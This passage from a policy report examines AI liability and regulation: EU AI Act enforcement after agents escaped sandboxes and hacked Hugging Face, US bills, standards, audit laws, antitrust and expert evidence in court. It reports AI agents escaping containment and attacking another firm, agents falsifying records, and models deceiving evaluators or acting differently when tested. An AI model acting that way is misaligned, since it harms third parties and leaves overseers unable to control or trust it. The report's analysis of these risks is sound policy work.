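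Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the dispute over these words public in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, as saying that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Placing a model on the market means supplying it commercially, and putting a system into service means supplying it for its intended purpose, so an agent's escape from a sandbox is neither. Scannell thinks legislators never imagined this kind of escape.

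An unnamed Commission official read the Act more broadly, saying that the Commission would not enforce it in the testing phase but that it would become enforceable if a model escaped and affected the EU market. On that reading, the July incident would qualify because Hugging Face has customers in Europe. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory. The comparison is a good argument for having a law that covers escapes, but a weaker argument that the Act already covers them, because the exemption refers to sale and a model can affect a market without being sold on it.

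The exemption has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but that exception does not cover an unplanned escape, so it does not help the Commission. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that "testing in real-world conditions" means temporary testing outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities.

The Commission has a stronger argument if one of the models was already on sale. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, on 9 July, two days before agents began the attack on Hugging Face. Tests of a model after its release do not count as "prior" testing. LawAI argues that once Sol brought the incident within the Act, OpenAI had to report on every model that played a significant part, including the unreleased one that did most of the damage. Sol did not have to be the main cause, because the definition of an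 incident covers indirect causes.

Article 55 could also apply, since it requires developers to assess systemic risks that come from a model's development. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the Commission's thinking, who said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI could answer that this duty, like the others, applies only to models the Act covers.

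On the wording alone, Scannell seems right about models that a company never intends to sell, and the Commission has a reasonable case about Sol. If Scannell is right, a company could avoid the EU's incident rules by running its riskiest tests only on unreleased models, which may well be its most capable. LawAI would extend reporting to internal models whose actions have a substantial effect inside the EU, but it doubts whether the current text supports that.

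Narrowing the exemption could also burden people who pose little danger. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that the Act may already apply to academics who publish models on sites such as GitHub or Hugging Face alongside their papers. Most would face much lighter duties than a frontier developer. Still, it is odd that a student who openly shares a small model might have legal obligations that a company avoids by not releasing a far more powerful one.

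### The Commission's inquiries

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. On 2 August 2026, it gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

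The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €20 billion, that would be €600 million. The Commission can fine a company for a failure that has not yet hurt anyone, so it does not have to wait for a disaster that leaves the company unable to pay.

The July hacks happened shortly before these powers began. Officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the Commission before making their incidents public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, a report carried by The Indian Express. If the Commission tries to fine either company over the hacks, it will probably also have to argue about timing. The Commission could say that the duties had already applied for almost a year, and the companies could respond that the penalties were not yet in force.

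The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that the safety requests went to about ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese developers, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office asked, among other things, whether models run in environments that they cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the office had judged them insufficient.

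Also in October, members of the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts told Virkkunen that leading developers were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices. They were concerned that many incidents might be going unreported.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said only that officials were still assessing the companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this was still the position on 6 December. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so a large fine could also start a trade dispute.

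### Proposals in Washington

The United States has no federal law like the EU's chapter on general-purpose models. A bipartisan group in the House of Representatives introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act in March 2026. According to *AI Liability Framework*, an online tracker, the bill would require developers to disclose how they train, evaluate and monitor their models, but not to make the models safer.

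A Senate proposal from September 2026 is more ambitious. According to the newsletter AI Central, senators were drafting a "duty of care" that would require frontier developers to design products that minimise catastrophic risks and to submit to federal assessments. The phrase comes from negligence law, but this duty would differ because federal assessors could judge whether a company was being careful while its model was still in development. To do so, they would need Congress to give them access to the model and the power to act on what they found.

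Two of the companies that such a law would regulate have asked for one. The same week, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements, including testing standards, independent audits and incident reporting. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

In November, Amodei set out a fuller plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but the plan would make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This waiting period is the most interesting part because it would regulate how a company uses a model internally, before any sale, which is where the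 EU's rules are weakest.

Federal law could also leave developers with fewer duties than they have now. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law, a rule known as pre-emption. In 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order in which he set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told advisers to draft a federal law that would override state rules. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, and California was still preparing to expand its own rules in late 2026.

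There is a decent argument for a single national law. Kevin Frazier argues in AI Frontiers that judges and state legislators lack the tools to manage AI risk consistently. A model released in California is available in Texas the same day, and filing the same incident report in three formats does little for safety. But this argument supports replacing state rules with federal ones that work at least as well. If Congress overrode the state safety laws before passing a replacement, developers would have fewer duties to test and report, and the public would depend even more on lawsuits.

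### Capture, small companies and ageing rules

The companies' enthusiasm for regulation is a reason to suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules or officials that are supposed to restrain it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for Amodei's November plan, according to Axios. The newsletter AI Central makes the argument at greater length. OpenAI's own engineering decisions led to the July incident, yet the proposed remedies were mostly audits, assessments and embedded evaluators, which large companies can afford and smaller rivals may not. The newsletter argues that none of these remedies deals with how companies build sandboxes or run dangerous tests.

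That last point is too strong. An evaluator inside OpenAI might have spotted the gap in its monitoring, and the AI Office has asked developers about containment. But the general worry is sound. A company that helps write a rule can make sure it already complies, and officials who rely on a company for information may come to share its view of the risks. Van der Merwe and colleagues think courts are harder to capture because cases come before many judges in different states. This is a good reason to keep liability alongside regulation, even if regulation is the main safeguard.

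The burden on small companies depends on where legislators set the threshold. Few small companies can afford a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Under the Commission's guidelines, a business that adapts someone else's model normally takes on a model developer's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most small companies that use AI would never come close. The burden would fall instead on new companies trying to catch up with the leaders, including those that publish their models' weights. Open-weight developers such as Meta have offices and managers, so they could host evaluators. AI Central suggests that open-weight developers could not, because they have no central organisation, but that may be true only of some volunteer projects. Open-weight developers would have more difficulty after release, because an order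 to withdraw a model does little about the copies that people have already downloaded.

The most serious problem is probably that the rules become outdated quickly. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. A model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train would take only about a ninth as many two years later. It would then fall well below California's threshold and just above the EU's, and a year later it would fall below both, though it would be no less dangerous. LawAI recommends that California instead apply the reporting duty to all general-purpose models from frontier developers, however little computing power went into training them. That would solve the problem for established developers, but not for a newcomer that reached the same ability with less computing power.

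The AI Act is already dated in this way. Its drafters adapted a law about systems with fixed purposes to cover chatbots, and within about two years officials were trying to apply it to agents that hacked other companies during tests. The Commission can change the computing threshold without a new Act, and it can revise its guidelines even more easily. This flexibility creates uncertainty for companies. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the Act as a space for perpetual experimentation and therefore less stable.

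Negligence law can still cover a danger that the written rules miss, unless the legislature protects companies from lawsuits in return for complying with those rules. Van der Merwe and colleagues would be cautious about giving developers this protection. With it, a company could follow a 2026 testing rule in 2029, know that the test no longer detected the main danger, and owe nothing to the people its model harmed.

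## The case for letting standards and independent audits define safety

A statute goes out of date more slowly if it leaves out the technical detail. The legislature sets the aim, experts write standards for meeting it, and independent auditors check whether companies follow those standards. When the research changes, the experts can revise the standards without waiting for a new law.

Regulation of electrical goods and company accounts already works roughly like this. European law requires a kettle to be safe, and engineers on a standards committee decide how to test the insulation. American law requires listed companies to publish accounts, but a private board writes most of the accounting rules, and an outside auditor checks that the company followed them. Few people would want a legislature to do that work instead.

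Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification of AI, argues that negligence law needs similar help. A jury decides what counted as reasonable care only after an injury, often long after the company made its choices. Fathom wants experts to keep the standard of care up to date so that companies know in advance what they must do.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

A standard starts out voluntary. A boiler maker might follow one on relief valves because customers expect it or a contract requires it, and a court might treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care. A legislature can give the standard more force.

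A legislature can make a private standard compulsory by referring to it in a law. Many American states and cities have done this with the National Electrical Code, which a private association writes. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, refers to standards much more weakly. It requires large developers to describe how they approach incorporating national and international standards into their safety frameworks, but it does not name a standard that they have to meet.

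The European Union uses a presumption of conformity. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard that covers particular requirements in a law. The Commission then checks the text against the law, as its *General FAQ* explains, and lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal if it is satisfied. After that, the authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers. A company can use another method, but it has to show that the method is good enough.

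The European presumption concerns compliance with the AI Act and does not by itself defeat a claim for compensation. A safe harbour can go further and reduce what a company owes to people it has injured.

### What the main standards require

The best-known American document is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in January 2023. It is voluntary and has four parts: govern, map, measure and manage. A company that follows it puts people in charge of AI risk, works out where a system could do harm, chooses ways to measure the danger, and decides how to respond. The framework does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable. Its drafters understood the technology, however. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a bill analysis, quotes at length a passage in which they warn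 that failures in complex AI systems are difficult to detect.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, also covers how a company manages AI. It requires the company to have an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An outside body can certify that the company does these things. The certificate is evidence that the company has a procedure for finding dangers, but even a company with an excellent procedure could have a dangerous model.

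The EU's harmonised standards are more closely tied to legal duties. The European Commission's request to the standards bodies links the standards to Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, which cover areas including risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. Those articles apply to "high-risk" systems, meaning those used for sensitive purposes such as sorting job applications, and not to frontier models as such.

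None of these documents sets a test for whether a model would escape its developer's control or deceive the people evaluating it. The NIST framework comes fairly close with its guidance that companies have a way to switch off a system that departs from its intended use. The AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stop it. But a switch helps only after someone notices the problem, and a deceptive model could delay that.

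Other rule-makers have addressed loss of control more directly. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires its signatories to assess it, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control. This counts against the view that technical bodies understand AI safety better than legislators do. But experts drafted the Code too, and standards committees mostly wrote about the risks they had been set up to consider.

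### Europe's late standards

In May 2023 the Commission gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025 to deliver the standards. It later moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect, according to slides published by the Council of the EU.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets the standards bodies save time by skipping the final vote on a draft if the consultation on it goes well. The drafters then address the comments in the next version of the standard, so a standard could gain legal force before they have answered known objections.

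The first standard written to support the Act, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. It covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to make sure its systems comply. The Commission listed it in the Official Journal in October (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Others are further behind. The risk management standard, probably the closest to AI safety, was still a draft out for comment in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). The cybersecurity standard went out for comment the same month and is listed for publication in January 2027 (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18282*).

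Legislators postponed parts of the law to wait for the standards. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments published in July moved the duties for many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk systems built into other products. The preamble to the amendments, *Regulation 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), cites the "delayed preparation of standards" and slow work by national governments as reasons for the postponement.

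So delegating the detail helped delay rules that Europe had already passed, by 16 months for many stand-alone systems and by a year for systems built into products. A standards committee may update a document faster than a parliament can amend a statute, but only after the first version is finished. The Code of Practice took less than a year to draft, which suggests that the formal standards process caused much of the delay.

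### Certification in exchange for protection

In its original 2025 form, California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Fathom sponsored the bill and hoped to become one of the certifiers.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis called the protection "near total immunity", because a claimant could overcome it only by proving intentional misconduct. The protection would also have covered companies that used a certified system. In the committee's example, a company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. One of the cars kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could recover nothing from the company or the software's developer.

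Making certification a complete defence could remove a developer's incentive to add safeguards that the certifier does not require. Suppose such a safeguard would cost $2 million and prevent $5 million of expected harm. If courts reliably punished carelessness, a developer that left it out could expect to pay about $5 million, so adding it would be cheaper. With certification as a complete defence, the developer could expect to pay nothing, and a purely self-interested one would leave the safeguard out. The committee also feared a race to the bottom, because certifiers would compete for customers and some customers would prefer the easiest test.

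The bargain has some merit. A developer with less to fear from test results would have more reason to let outsiders look. If the certifier's tests were good, they might find dangers that no jury would have blamed a developer for missing. But the benefit depends entirely on the tests, which would have to stay good for as long as the certificate lasted. A narrower safe harbour would probably be better. It could cover only the dangers the certifier had tested for, and end when the developer learned that a test no longer worked.

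The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to a weaker version in April 2025. Courts would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, but a claimant could rebut this with contrary evidence. Claimants in negligence cases already have to prove carelessness, so the presumption would probably have given developers little extra protection. Successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that even the presumption was later dropped. For a time the bill instead proposed creating a state commission to write safety standards, but amendments in August 2026 removed that as well.

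### Published frameworks and "trust but verify"

SB 53 relies on companies to write their own standards. A developer with a frontier model and annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that describes how it decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, and how it uses outside assessors. The framework must also cover internal use, including the risk of a model getting around oversight. But the law does not prescribe what the answers should be, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) points out.

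The company then has a legal duty to follow what it wrote, with a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking a promise that used to be a voluntary policy on a website. This suits a field where nobody knows the right rule, because a company that invents a better safeguard can bind itself to use it. But a cautious company that makes specific promises may take on more legal risk than one that makes vague promises. A company can also weaken its promise later. If a new model exceeds a limit in the framework, the company can raise the limit, provided that it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

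*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends California's SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose evidence about the results, and gives public bodies some ability to check. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which followed Governor Newsom's veto of the stricter SB 1047.

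So far California has trusted AI developers much more than it has checked them. Before passing SB 53, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. Officials then concluded that the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to build on the law by strengthening the organisations that evaluate models, making sure the state receives enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that can automate AI research. These proposals are sensible, and without them the state would have little evidence to learn from.

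The list of contributors also shows how small this field is. Since working on the report, one writer has joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. People with this expertise are the ones who could audit a frontier developer, but many have worked for one or may soon do so.

### The new audit laws

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that from January 2028 each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following the company's own safety framework. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one.

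According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must describe any material departure from the rules, recommend improvements, and assess whether the senior staff responsible for safety have enough authority.

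California, by contrast, passed two laws about auditors in September 2026, but neither requires anyone to hire one. AB 1405 creates a public register, and from January 2029 only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of compliance with state AI law. According to a summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. That leaves auditors with a reason to stay on good terms with a company that might later hire them.

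The other law is what remains of SB 813. It requires a state agency to set out, by January 2028, how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. Developers do not have to use them. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that AI caused harm. A court would probably have considered such an audit anyway. In opposing the original bill, the Consumer Attorneys of California argued that companies could already defend themselves by showing that they complied with good standards.

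The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, still opposed the final version because it might make voluntary audits a practical necessity. But if an audit is useful evidence of care, some pressure to get one seems reasonable. The alliance's stronger complaint, that nobody could tell which standards counted as "identified", is fair because the law directs working groups to help identify standards but does not specify who makes the final choice.

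These laws may lead to stronger ones. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted by MLex (2026), expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". A draft federal bill, the "Great American AI Act", would have the government license organisations to audit large frontier developers, according to DLA Piper (2026). Virginia has ordered a study of the idea.

### What an auditor can find out

A financial auditor can check a company's claim to have $40 million in the bank by asking the bank, but an AI auditor has no comparable independent source to consult about whether a model would deceive its developer. The best evidence usually comes from the developer's own tests and records, and the model may have behaved differently in those tests because it recognised them.

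Accountants also share fairly detailed rules about what counts as revenue or debt. According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that AI auditing has no such objective standards, and warned that a register of auditors without them would "breed distrust". The Chamber represents companies that would have to pay for audits, but safety researchers have described much the same problem with evaluations.

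The Illinois law partly avoids this difficulty by having auditors check compliance. An auditor can establish that a company promised five tests before releasing a model and ran only four, without having to decide whether all five would have detected the danger. That makes the audit feasible, but a company with a weak framework could pass it every year. Kevin Frazier, writing in AI Frontiers, calls the general problem "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork but their systems do not become safer.

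Still, checking whether a company keeps its promises is worthwhile because an auditor can find some failures, such as the gap in OpenAI's monitoring in July, without advances in the science of evaluation. Tests may also improve, as supporters of "trust but verify" expect, if outsiders use them on several companies' models and publish the results.

Access is a harder practical problem. The Illinois law entitles the auditor to everything "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. But the company may make the auditor read sensitive material on its premises and forbid copying or even note-taking. Some of these restrictions are justified, since stolen model weights or cyberattack instructions could do great harm, but the restrictions also make it hard to check a long technical record carefully. The public sees only a redacted report, and Latham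 & Watkins note that the state also gets a redacted copy. Officials may therefore have to trust the auditor about the parts they most need to understand.

The fines may do little to deter a company that expects to hide something serious. Even for a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold for large companies, the maximum fine of $3 million is about 0.6% of annual revenue. A damaging audit report could cost the company more in lost customers, which gives it another reason to argue over what the auditor sees and publishes.

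Anthropic proposed stronger powers in June 2026. According to *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly privacy committee, the company wanted evaluators to have access to a developer's most capable models and its unredacted risk report. They could then publish a review saying whether they agreed with the developer's main conclusions, and would be mostly free to criticise as long as they protected confidential information. Such a review would be much closer to an audit of the danger itself. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block models that failed high safety standards, as aviation authorities can with aircraft.

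Audits need qualified auditors, and Latham & Watkins expect a shortage, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. The Illinois audits are also due to begin a year before California's register becomes compulsory, so the first auditors may have to develop their methods as they work.

Accounting had a similar problem. Enron's auditors approved its accounts before the company collapsed in 2001, and Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. California's agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from its register, but regular inspections would do more, because a customer that has received a favourable audit has no reason to complain about it.

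### Why developers cannot simply agree on limits

The companies could in theory write common safety limits without waiting for legislators or auditors. On 4 September 2026, the three lawmakers who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws asked the leading developers to do so. They wanted the developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework and let third parties verify it, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

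Rival companies that agree to delay their products or limit what those products can do risk violating American competition law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and companies that make such a pact compete less, so customers may have to pay more or wait longer for something better.

A good motive may not protect them from antitrust liability. In National Society of Professional Engineers v United States (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price for work, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap, badly designed structures that endangered the public. The Supreme Court refused to weigh that danger against the benefits of competition. It held that the usual test of reasonableness does not allow "a defense based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". The Court said that anyone who thought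 competition was too dangerous in a particular industry had to persuade Congress.

AI developers who argue that a race forces everyone to cut corners are making almost the same argument as the engineers. A court might distinguish the cases, because the engineers' rule suppressed price bargaining and was only loosely connected to safety. A temporary limit on a specific dangerous ability would be more closely related to the harm it is meant to prevent. But the 1978 decision is a serious obstacle if the companies' defence is that they would be careless unless they agreed not to compete.

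Agreements about how to test a model carry much less antitrust risk than agreements about when to release it. Courts generally accept that common standards can help customers, and companies can still compete to do better on the same test. But standards committees can abuse their position. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting with new voters to keep a rival plastic product out of the National Electrical Code. In Allied Tube v Indian Head (1988), the Supreme Court held that the standard-setting process did not make them immune from antitrust law. SB 813 requires its working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies and gives them no antitrust exemption. The engineers can probably discuss test methods without much legal difficulty, but they should not discuss release dates or prices.

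On 18 September, two weeks after the lawmakers' appeal, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

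The subscribers will need to prove an agreement, and public support for the same policy from several executives is usually weak evidence of one. Companies also have broad protection when they ask the government to regulate them, even if the regulation would reduce competition. But even a weak lawsuit can be expensive, and fear of another may discourage companies from discussing a danger they have all seen.

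Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. That seems about right for sharing incident reports and test methods. Regulators could say in advance which exchanges are acceptable, without creating an exemption that companies might use to hide price-fixing. Guidance would help less with a joint decision to slow down, because regulators cannot overrule the Supreme Court or stop private customers from suing.

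A statutory limit avoids the problem, since a company that obeys the law has not made a deal with its rivals. Technical experts could still decide how to measure the danger, but elected legislators would have to take responsibility for making every developer stop at the same point.

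## How much courts, lawmakers and regulators know about AI safety

All of these approaches need somebody in authority to understand the technology. Supporters of the general law expect judges to learn what they need from expert witnesses. Advance regulation needs officials who can read a developer's safety report and notice what is missing. Even under strict liability or private standards, a court or an agency has to decide whether a model caused a death, or whether a certifier's tests were good enough. In a trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, the judge stopped a leading AI researcher from telling the jury that AI could cause a catastrophe, though this does not prove that courts are unready.

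### What the jury in Musk v Altman did not hear

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. In 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and others, alleging that they had betrayed its charitable mission by turning it into a for-profit business. That mission was to develop AI safely for everyone's benefit, so Musk's lawyers called Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has studied AI for nearly fifty years, to explain the dangers of AI.

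The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) lists the four opinions that Russell offered:

- AI is a powerful and transformative technology.
- It carries substantial risks unless people learn more about how it works and how to control it.
- Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people at almost everything) despite those risks.
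- The risks could become catastrophic if nobody adequately addressed them.

OpenAI asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to exclude all four. It argued that the first three were irrelevant, partly because Russell had not examined its safety practices. She rejected that argument, found Russell qualified and admitted those three.

She excluded the fourth because Russell's report cited other people's estimates of the probability of human extinction. Musk's lawyers confirmed that Russell did not adopt those numbers as his own. An expert witness may not just pass on what others have said, because the other side cannot cross-examine those people. The judge also thought such numbers could unfairly prejudice the jury. At the hearing, according to Local News Matters, OpenAI's lawyer described the estimate as a 1 to 3% risk each year for ten years, which adds up to 10 to 26% over the decade. He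 said it had no scientific basis and might make jurors worry about their own families.

Musk's lawyer tried again on 30 April, before the jury came in, and told the judge that "we all could die". NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) quotes the judge's reply: "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." She accepted that there were risks and said a federal court might one day hold a trial on them.

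When Russell testified on 4 May, the jury still heard a good deal about AI safety. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that he described cybersecurity threats, misalignment and a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety". ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) adds discrimination, lost jobs and chatbot users who spiral into psychosis.

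None of it affected the result. On 18 May an advisory jury of nine took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. The cut-off dates fell between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim (IBTimes Australia, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*). The court never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Musk's side said it would appeal (Michigan Public, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

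The exclusion looks like ordinary evidence law. In the same order, the judge considered an economic expert's estimate that Musk's contributions accounted for 50 to 75% of OpenAI's value. She found that he had adequately explained how he reached the figure, imprecise as it was. She excluded a former OpenAI executive's social media posts about his reasons for leaving, but allowed testimony about an article on AI regulation from a former board member who co-wrote it. In each case she asked where the claim came from and whether anyone could question its source. Her April remark was about relevance, and it was also reasonable, because a court can decide whether a charity kept its promises without knowing the odds of extinction.

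The ruling seems to have been too broad. The objection to borrowed probabilities did not apply to the plain statement that AI could cause a catastrophe, so a narrower ruling could have let Russell say that without any numbers. Excluding the statement probably did little harm in a case about a charity, but it would matter much more in a case about whether a developer had carelessly risked a disaster.

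### How a court learns technical facts

Judges in most countries are not scientists, and American courts rely mainly on experts hired by the parties. One such expert, Russell, charged $5,000 an hour. The opposing party can ask the judge to exclude an expert's testimony before the jury hears it. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the expert to be qualified and the testimony to be relevant and based on a reliable method.

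The leading case on reliability is Daubert v Merrell Dow (1993), in which two families claimed that a morning sickness drug had caused birth defects. The Supreme Court suggested that judges ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other researchers have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, whether standards govern its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. Judges need not apply every factor. Russell's long experience and the evidence of massive private investment in AI were enough to support his opinion about incentives.

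A federal judge can also appoint an independent expert, though few do. English courts have more control over experts. They decide which expert evidence to allow, they can make the parties share one expert, and every expert's main duty is to the court. These rules help with witnesses who say whatever their client wants, but they do little if most people who understand frontier models have worked for a frontier developer.

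Some findings in AI safety should pass these tests easily. An expert who says that agents falsified records in about 7% of the transcripts examined, as METR found after the July incident, can produce the transcripts and explain the counting. The error rate of an evaluation is harder to establish. Suppose an evaluation catches nine in ten deceptive models and wrongly flags one honest model in ten. If 10 out of 200 models are deceptive, it will flag 9 of them along with 19 honest ones, so a flagged model is more likely to be honest. Nobody knows the true rates. Researchers can deliberately train models to deceive and see how many an evaluation catches, but a model that learned to deceive without anyone intending it may behave differently.

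Forecasts of events that have never happened are harder still. Weil's formula for punitive damages requires an expert to estimate the expected harm from a catastrophe. After the Russell ruling, a lawyer would be unwise to rely on a survey of other researchers' beliefs, so the expert would have to work out an estimate by a method the court could examine.

A court that rejects a weak measurement is using the rules of evidence as intended, not showing ignorance. But the claimant normally has the burden of proof, so in practice an immature science favours the developer.

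### What judges and lawmakers know

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 American federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. About 45% said their court administration had not provided training on AI tools, and another 16% were not sure. Fewer than four in ten knew they had been offered training, and three-quarters of those attended. Judges with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply, and only six of those who replied were appeal judges.

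The survey asked about using AI at work, not about AI safety, though judges do learn something from using AI. More than 60% had tried an AI tool in their work. One had heard about a colleague who asked for a summary of a transcript and got one that included an invented witness. A judge who knows that story is less likely to assume that a model does only what its programmers intended, but the story would not prepare the judge for a model that behaves well because it has detected that it is being tested.

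There is no good measure of what judges know about AI safety itself. A useful survey would ask them questions such as whether a developer can look up the reason for a model's answer, and whether passing a safety test proves that a model is safe. Counting law school courses on AI would not help much, because a course on drafting contracts with a chatbot would count the same as one on liability for escaped agents. Legal scholarship is easier to assess. Weil, Ramakrishnan, and van der Merwe and colleagues engage closely with safety research, but a court may never see their work unless a lawyer cites it.

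The Federal Judicial Center, which handles research and education for the federal courts, published an introduction to AI for federal judges in 2023. It also sends them the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, whose fourth edition (Kagan, Kaye and colleagues, 2025) is the first to include a guide to AI. The *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025) explains how developers train and test models, then concentrates on bias and on algorithms that predict human behaviour. Baker and Hobart want judges to ask whether anyone is using a model for something it was not designed to do, and whether the people deciding the case understand its limits.

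Those are good questions, although the guide contains at least one technical mistake. The program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016 began by studying games between human players, and only a later version did without them. Baker and Hobart write that the 2016 program improved without training data. A judge who believed this could still decide nearly every AI case correctly.

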